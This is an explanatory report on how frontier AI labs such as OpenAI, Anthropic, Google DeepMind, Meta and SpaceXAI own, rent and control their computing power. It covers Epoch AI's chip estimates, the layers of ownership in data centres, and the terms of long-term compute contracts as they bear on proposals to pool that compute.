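# Who controls the computing power of frontier AI labs: rented capacity, ownership and what pooling it would require

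## What it means to own, rent and control AI computing power

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that develop the most capable AI models. They do this on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The main kinds are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Compute is the capacity of these chips to train, test and run models. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the size of the industry from company disclosures, satellite images and permits. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides five leading labs into two groups. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own almost none of the compute they use and rent it, mostly from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) belong to larger companies and mainly use their parents' chips.

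Ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a lab can use. Google rents part of its compute to other firms and uses more of it for other internal purposes, so a large portion never reaches Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. OpenAI owns very little hardware, but it may have had slightly more usable compute than any other lab at the end of 2025, based on the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

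The difference between owning and renting compute matters for some proposals to govern advanced AI, which would merge rival labs into a single supervised project. This would involve pooling, which means putting several labs' compute under one operator that decides what to use it for. The project would control only the compute that the labs could bring with them or that others handed over. A lab that owns a cluster outright can bring the cluster, but a lab that rents one can bring only its contract, and perhaps not even that if the provider objects. A lot of compute also lies outside the specialist labs. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

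### What the labs use compute for

Training a model is one long job in which thousands of connected chips adjust the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024, one of the largest training runs known at the time, according to Epoch AI. Research consists of many smaller experiments that help a lab work out how to train the model. Together, these can use more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and it takes up chips for as long as people keep using the model.

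Labs divide their compute among these uses differently, and the split changes from year to year. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, the best evidence is its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Citing the S-1, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That would leave at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

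Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides what each workload gets. It also reports that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A new operator who took over those chips and wanted to use more of them for research or safety testing would therefore have to take capacity from paying customers.

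### Two ways of counting

Labs use several makes of chip, so a chip count alone is a poor measure of computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures any accelerator against Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second in a chip's specification by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion), then multiplies the result by the number of chips. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses their 16-bit speed. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips about 0.66. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had installed for Anthropic in Indiana by the end of 2025 count as about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

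The unit compares only specifications. It leaves out memory, the speed of the network between chips, and how well a lab's software runs on a given make of chip, so two fleets with the same count may do quite different amounts of useful work.

The other measure is electrical. IT power is the peak draw of a data centre's computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead, and at this scale it is given in megawatts or gigawatts. The power of the whole facility is 20 to 50% higher, according to Epoch AI. At a site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility, given the hot summers and the type of cooling. In press accounts, it is often unclear which of the two a figure refers to. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Anthropic expects more than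 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026. If that is facility power, the corresponding IT power is between 2.3 and 2.9 gigawatts. Both measures describe capacity, and average consumption is 60 to 80% of it because of idle time and maintenance.

The amount of compute a gigawatt can support depends on the chips. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's models, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 690,000 H100s. The same power would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents using Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, or about 750,000 using Trainium2. Power is therefore the better measure of what a site can hold, while H100-equivalents are more useful for comparing what the installed chips can do.

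### The layers of a data centre

Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, that run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The owner and operator are often different companies, as they are at the campus in Abilene, Texas. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents as of 1 November 2026. Those totals include estimates for the last two of its eight buildings, because Oracle had confirmed only six as delivered by September.

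The bottom layer is the land and the grid connection. Lancium, a former cryptocurrency miner, owns the campus, and its role is limited to land and power infrastructure (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). The electricity comes partly from the grid and partly from gas-fired generation on the site.

Another company, Crusoe, leases the site from Lancium. It built the data halls and leases them to Oracle, for 15 years according to DCD's *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a feature in a data-centre trade magazine. To help pay for this, Crusoe raised $15 billion in debt and equity, including $9.6 billion in loans from JPMorgan. The investment firm Blue Owl was among the managers of the funds.

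Oracle owns the chips. In 2025 it was in talks to spend as much as $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for the site. Epoch AI notes that the term "hyperscaler" usually covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and only sometimes Oracle. For the question of who supplies the labs, it makes more sense to reserve the term for the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A neocloud is a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Nscale. Hyperscalers and neoclouds also trade with each other. Microsoft, for example, rents compute from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers.

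Chips in one hall are of limited use for a large training run until a network connects them. The network layer consists of switches and cables inside a campus, and fibre between campuses if a lab wants several to work together. At Abilene, the network most likely comes with Oracle's racks. Keith Heyde, OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, told DCD that the best size for a training site is one to two gigawatts, because beyond that the cables get too long.

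It is harder to tell from outside who operates a data centre. Baxtel, a directory of data centres, lists Oracle as running the capacity for OpenAI, while Epoch AI describes Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility. They could both be right if one company runs the power and cooling and another runs the servers, which is a common arrangement in rented buildings.

The next layer above the staff is the management software, which assigns machines to customers, controls who can log in, and starts and stops jobs. A cloud company normally has its own, and a lab may add another layer on top. Anthropic, for instance, has written software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The top layer, the workload, is the only one that plainly belongs to the lab,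 which at Abilene is OpenAI. It consists of the lab's models, its data and the code that runs them.

OpenAI's largest cluster uses Oracle's chips in Crusoe's buildings on Lancium's land, with financing from JPMorgan and others. The plan before Stargate would have added Microsoft to this chain of suppliers, which would have leased the capacity from Oracle and provided it to OpenAI, as DCD reported. At another site north of Dallas, Core Scientific leases its data centre to CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI, and Heyde says that OpenAI deals only with CoreWeave. The chain is shorter at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, because its owner, SpaceXAI, is itself a lab, though SpaceX now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google.

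### Four meanings of control

With the layers split up in this way, the question of who controls a cluster has no single answer. "Control" can mean title, a contractual right to use the cluster, operational control, or the power to refuse or withdraw capacity. An analysis has to specify which of these four each party holds, whether it is a lab, a cloud company, a lender or a chip vendor.

Title is legal ownership of the chips or the building, and it is often unclear who holds it. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally and warns that some of the compute it lists under one name may belong in part to a developer or to outside investors, often through a company set up for that purpose. This is true of some of xAI's data centres. Even a cluster that a technology company owns outright may be collateral for a loan, which gives the lender a claim on it if the owner stops paying.

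OpenAI and Anthropic mostly have a contractual right to use computing power. A lab can buy cloud service, which obliges the provider to supply a certain kind of capacity, or lease equipment, which gives it specific machines for a fixed period while someone else keeps title. Anthropic does both, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists cloud fees, equipment leases, rented data-centre space and energy among its costs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. They would be its own only in a loose sense, because under the strategy, called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the property, power and operations, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity, according to UA.News.

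A right to use computing power can also be limited to the capacity in the contract. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to take the next expansion at Abilene, and that Crusoe is now building two more data halls there for Microsoft. Being the main user of the campus did not give OpenAI a lasting claim to the adjacent plot.

Operational control is the practical ability to decide what runs on a cluster, inspect it and stop it. A lab that pays for compute may not have this control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to customers on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute behind that service and books all the revenue, but Epoch AI cautions that a lab in this position may be unable to move the chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that this compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. Conversely, a cloud company's engineers may be technically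 able to halt a customer's jobs even though its contract forbids them to.

That last case is why the power to refuse or withdraw capacity should be treated separately. Halting a job stops work on the machines, whereas withdrawing capacity ends the customer's right to use them, which a party can do lawfully only if the contract or a public authority allows it. Refusal happens before the customer has the capacity. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, discussed a five-gigawatt, $100 billion data centre, but the talks fell apart in 2024, partly because Microsoft had grown wary of spending so much on a growing rival. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, which is worth up to $120.5 billion and runs on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, allows withdrawal. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, Tom's Hardware reports from the filing. A competing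 lab could therefore lawfully take back the chips Anthropic uses by the middle of 2027.

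## How much computing power each frontier lab uses, and who owns it

At the end of 2025, the five leading labs together had access to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, according to median estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch AI judges that the 90% interval in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owned the chips |
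|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, with perhaps a tenth rented from clouds |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI, since bought by SpaceX, with perhaps a tenth at other sites or in clouds |

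OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that rent nearly all their computing power, account for 2.93 million of the total, or about 48%. That share would be 53% if Google DeepMind's true figure were at the bottom of its interval and 41% if it were at the top, assuming the other labs' figures stayed the same.

The estimates cover the chips available to each lab for research, training and inference, including idle chips. They come from five separate models of very different quality.

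### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

The OpenAI estimate is the best documented of the large ones because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts from the last figure and adjusts it for three possible errors. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the true number could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. The company's own total could also be slightly off, and Epoch AI allows for this with a correction skewed slightly upward. The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant IT power or the power of whole facilities. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, and otherwise divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to convert it to IT power. The corrected IT power has a median of 1,950 megawatts and a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

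Technology companies usually quote IT power, which is one reason to favour that interpretation. The other is that interpreting the figure as facility power would give OpenAI just over a million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. The second argument would be close to circular on its own, so it needs support from evidence that doesn't involve power.

The next step is to work out which chips used this power. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia hardware in 2025. It had signed deals for AMD chips and a custom Broadcom chip, but Epoch AI assumes that neither had reached a significant scale. OpenAI also reportedly rents on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled what Nvidia sold that year, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Nvidia was switching from its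 Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to the more efficient Blackwell generation, so a longer delay would mean that less of the power OpenAI added in 2025 went to Blackwell chips.

With 1,950 megawatts, OpenAI could have run about 1.34 million H100s or, using only GB200s (a type of Blackwell chip), the equivalent of about 2.36 million H100s. The mix of chips that Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

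The cross-check uses spending instead of electricity. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the very end of 2025, then divides that rate by the price of renting chips from cloud providers. The result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million, supports the IT-power reading. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. The close match a year later is probably partly luck, although the intervals overlap in both years.

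### Anthropic: a rival's memo and a campus in Indiana

Anthropic has published no comparable series. Tom's Hardware notes that its S-1 gives neither its capacity in gigawatts nor a breakdown by make of chip. In a memo to its own investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The memo is the main evidence for that date, but Epoch AI calls it potentially biased and widens the estimate to a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

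Converting Anthropic's power into chips adds relatively little uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of that power. They deliver about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Nvidia chips and Google TPUs in the rest of the fleet deliver about 977. The blended average is 865 per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI raised the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80%, the median estimate fell by only 15%, from about 1.3 million to 1.11 million. If the estimate is badly wrong, the error is probably in the 1.4-gigawatt power figure.

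That number may be too high. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, but according to the memo it had about 74% of OpenAI's power. Applying the spending ratio to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would give Anthropic about 730,000, which is below the bottom of the published interval. An overestimate would be surprising, since OpenAI had a motive to make a competitor look small.

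Epoch AI offers several explanations for the gap, including Anthropic's use of cheaper chips and differences in accounting. Another is that Anthropic's capacity grew mostly towards the end of the year. The timing of its largest site fits this explanation well. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in November 2025 that Amazon had opened an $11 billion campus for Anthropic weeks earlier. A campus that opens in the autumn adds little to that year's spending, even though its full capacity is included in the December total.

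That campus, near New Carlisle in Indiana, is the centre of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to supply Anthropic with Trainium chips, and is the best physical evidence for the estimate. Besides the 470,000 H100-equivalents there, Amazon had about 200,000 at a data centre in Mississippi. At least one industry analyst assigns the Mississippi capacity to Anthropic, though it is less clear than in Indiana that Anthropic is the only user. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents across the two sites.

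To reach a total of 1.19 million, Anthropic would therefore need roughly as much again from Nvidia chips, Google TPUs and Trainium chips at other sites. Anthropic rented large numbers of those, so the total is plausible, but the two campuses are evidence for only about half of it. As another check, Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts powered Trainium2 chips, Anthropic was using about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity. Epoch AI finds this share believable because Anthropic is by far the chip's largest outside customer.

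### How Google, Meta and SpaceX divide their fleets

For labs inside larger companies, researchers know fairly well how many chips the parent company owns but have to guess how many the lab gets.

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three-quarters of them in its own TPUs. Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of these, or 3.4 million, were already installed and running. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025, but she didn't specify whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed. That half includes chips that outside customers such as Anthropic rent. It also includes most business use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models, so some of it also counts as DeepMind compute.

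The model assigns Google DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, because Google seemed to sell less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Anthropic was probably using under a million H100-equivalents for all its inference. It assigns DeepMind 57% of the half that stays inside Google, a share that covers research, training and consumer uses of Gemini. Together these come to 46% of the installed fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

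The 57% is largely a judgement call. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also gets its compute more cheaply, because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company a margin. Both facts suggest that DeepMind's research compute was on the scale of OpenAI's. But Google also needs AI chips for search, maps, translation and an advertising business about as large as Meta's. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes about 40% of Google's total compute to DeepMind's training alone. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's split, since adding consumer use of Gemini could leave nothing for those other products.

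Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running. Its AI lab shares them mainly with the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. These systems are also large models, and they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but capital spending covers more than AI chips. Mark Zuckerberg later promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute". Analysts have put the split at about half and half, some of them only in passing on a podcast. Epoch AI uses a median of 52%, which it calls "vibe-sy", with a range from 33% to 81%.

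Meta also signed large contracts in 2025 to rent computing power from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, but little of that capacity was running by the end of the year. Part of the evidence is in CoreWeave's accounts, which show that only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each made up more than 10% of its revenue in early 2026. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about a third of the contract's full annual rate. Epoch AI adds about 91,000 rented H100-equivalents to Meta's total, with a range from zero to 279,000.

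In any pooling plan, "Google DeepMind's compute" and "Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute" would mean whatever computing power the parent company currently allocates to the lab. The parent can change that allocation whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company could list the chips it includes.

SpaceXAI's computing power in 2025 is the easiest to estimate because almost all of it sat in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, for which SpaceX has published chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, and adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented cloud capacity. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second phase of Colossus 2 was already running. A later run of the estimation model that allows for this gives a total of 635,000, compared with 615,000 in the published table.

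In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. That left SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that SpaceX had by the middle of the year, according to Epoch AI. Google was due to take another 110,000 chips from October, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has also signed up to rent capacity. The amount Anthropic rents has probably grown too. Its monthly payment, $1.25 billion under the May agreement, is due to reach about $3.1 billion in December, according to figures that Tom's Hardware took from the S-1. SpaceX has kept building, and Epoch AI put Colossus 2 alone at 1.48 million H100-equivalents in late November. The number of chips left for SpaceXAI could therefore have risen or fallen since the summer.

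### Models that run in someone else's cloud

The compute of OpenAI and Anthropic is also hard to count because cloud companies sell access to the labs' models on their own platforms. The chips that run the models for those customers could count as the cloud company's or the lab's, and the two labs account for them differently.

Epoch AI counts the chips that run cloud-hosted Claude models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. It estimates from revenue figures that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares that year, which was about half of its gross margin on these sales. If the margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received 20 to 40% of the revenue, so total sales through them were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI's estimate is roughly $1 billion, or 20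 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. The share of compute is smaller because most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training.

Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, and paid nothing for the chips that ran them. Epoch AI leaves out the computing power of those chips. It could be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed probably don't include it.

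The table thus includes hosted models for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Treating both labs the same way would widen OpenAI's lead. OpenAI would have up to 2.2 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million with hosted models included, or 1.74 million and about 1.07 million without them. The count without hosted models is the better guide to what the labs could contribute to a pool, since they may be unable to redirect the hosted capacity.

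### The labs' share of the world's compute

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI's share comes to between 10 and 15%. The median estimates for all five labs add up to 38% of the 16 million. They would make up about half of the 12 million, though assuming a longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five labs together probably used less than half of the computing power in operation. Much of the rest likely went to smaller developers, openly released models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

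Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns about a quarter. Meta was the only one of the five without a cloud business at the time, although it may start selling some of its capacity. Other owners include businesses that buy their own machines, neoclouds, national laboratories and the companies behind projects that foreign governments support, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". Such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies rather than states seem to own most of them, according to Epoch AI.

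These ownership figures are based on chip makers' sales, so they include hardware not yet installed. They also assign rented chips to the cloud company, so the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google count towards both Google's quarter of the world total and Anthropic's 1.19 million. Counting only installed chips, Google's 3.4 million still exceeds the 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic used together. A pool containing everything those two labs use would hold 18 to 24% of the world's running AI compute, and the companies that own the pooled chips would still have far more outside the pool.

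Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about a million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter American export controls halted Nvidia's official sales. The 5% excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, but Epoch AI doubts that it reaches the millions needed to close the gap. Because the figure covers all Chinese buyers together, it can't be used to rank developers such as DeepSeek against the American labs. Revenue is one sign of how much capacity Chinese developers can afford to rent. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according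 to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

### Growth during 2026

The December 2025 figures are already well out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

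Anthropic has grown faster than that. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Muppidi and Huang expect Anthropic to have more than 3.5 gigawatts this year, which would be at least two and a half times the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo if both figures refer to IT power. Anthropic aims to double its capacity again in 2027.

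Anthropic's 2025 fleet provided 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts of IT power would give it about 3 million H100-equivalents. If the 3.5 gigawatts refers to the power of whole facilities, the total would be 2 to 2.5 million. These rough estimates are probably too low because newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. The TPUs that Google's partners began installing for Anthropic this year provide about 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

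No comparable late-2026 total exists for OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which now looks too high for Anthropic.

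Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's cluster at Abilene had 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has roughly quadrupled since. By its count, Amazon's New Carlisle campus grew by about three-quarters over roughly the same period, to 818,000. Oracle and Amazon own the new chips, so this growth did not change who owns the hardware.

### Chips and sites without a big cloud company

Anthropic has started to obtain some of its chips and buildings separately, instead of getting both as a service from a hyperscaler. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a special-purpose company, AI XPV Platform, that exists to borrow money, buy racks of TPUs totaling more than a gigawatt, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Earlier reports had said that Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs in 2026, but it is leasing at least this first large batch from the company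 that owns it.

Anthropic leases data halls at five sites from Fluidstack, a neocloud, which leases them from the developers that build them. Epoch AI lists the sites' planned IT power.

| Site | Developer | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW |
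| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW |
| Total | | 1,428 MW |

The total slightly exceeds the figure in OpenAI's memo for all of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, but little of it was running by the summer of 2026. At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in New York State, one building with 42 megawatts was operating in August, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026). Epoch AI expected a second building by the end of October and the third in March 2027. The site shows how widely ownership and use can be divided. AI XPV Platform owns the chips, companies that TeraWulf set up own the buildings, Fluidstack holds the lease, and Anthropic is the likely user.

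Other agreements involve Anthropic more directly in the data centres it uses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a July TeraWulf filing for a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* mentions another twenty-year deal, with Riot Platforms. According to *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push*, Anthropic has also reached more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American data centres totalling over a gigawatt, and meant to operate these sites itself. Accounts of its later IPO filing say that outside partners will handle operations under Anthropic Direct. Either Anthropic changed its plan or the reports describe different sites. This matters because a company that runs its own data centre can decide who has physical access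 to the machines.

Anthropic's clearest step towards owning chips is its agreement with AMD. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that Anthropic plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and Tom's Hardware describes the contract in the S-1 as a hardware supply agreement with first deliveries in 2027. If Anthropic owns those chips itself, they will be the first large fleet it has owned. It could equally have another special-purpose company buy them, as it did with the TPUs.

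OpenAI's largest projects use only hardware owned by other companies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports, from announcements made in 2025, that SoftBank will own the hardware at the Stargate sites in Ohio and in Milam County, Texas, and Oracle will own it at all the others. SoftBank is a Stargate partner but not one of the usual cloud companies. The Milam site had no power online in July 2026. At its planned 857 megawatts, it would hold about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026). That is more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

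## Long-term compute contracts: minimum payments, leases and exits

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their chips, so the computing power they can count on depends on the terms of their contracts, including how easily each side can leave. Anthropic's contracts are better documented because it had to describe them in its S-1, filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 and 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the 10 November amendment listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power and supporting infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

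The heaviest payments come in the late 2020s. After the first year, about $381 billion is due over the 39 months to the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. The $449 billion due after 2030 is spread over 15 years, an average of $30 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. That revenue would have to grow by at least 70% to cover the average yearly payments through 2030 on contracts Anthropic has already signed, before salaries and other costs.

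### From reservation to expiry

AI labs usually sign large compute contracts before the hardware exists. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, which it expected to come online from 2027. Its contract with Microsoft dates from November 2025, but the period in which it must spend the agreed sum began only this November. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors it had bought the capacity behind its recent revenue 12 to 18 months in advance.

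Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that if the company reserves too little computing power, it loses customers to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026, so that scenario must have become much more optimistic.

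Sometimes a contract also depends on a building that the provider hasn't yet leased when it makes the deal. Anthropic has a contract worth about $41.3 billion with the neocloud Lambda, and either side can end $34.9 billion of it (about 85%) if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a facility in time.

The supplier then delivers the capacity in blocks, called tranches, as buildings get power and racks arrive. The customer normally tests each tranche before accepting it. Nscale, another neocloud, can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. SpaceXAI charged a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while it handed over the first chips.

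Anthropic pays for most of this capacity "as compute becomes available to us", according to its filing. Suppliers have yet to deliver most of it, so only $70.7 billion, or 8% of the $900.9 billion, falls due in the next year. The bill will still rise quickly. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and the amount due in the next year is about 1.8 times that quarter's annualized rate. Once a tranche arrives, Anthropic pays for the chips even if demand falls and they sit idle.

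Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft also set minimum spending, whereas a customer with an ordinary cloud account pays less if it uses less. Anthropic has to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Over the length of each contract, these minimums average about $16.5 billion, $11 billion and $6.7 billion a year.

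If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, an arrangement called a true-up. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier confidential draft of the prospectus, quotes the rule: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Mint describes the same arrangement for Amazon.

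Suppose Anthropic buys only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, when the contract expires. It pays for those services along the way and then owes the remaining $20 billion of the $110 billion minimum, so each dollar's worth of services has cost it about $1.22. If it buys more than $110 billion of services, it pays only for what it buys. This example assumes that Amazon settles the minimum once, at the end. If the contract also set yearly minimums, Anthropic could owe a shortfall much sooner.

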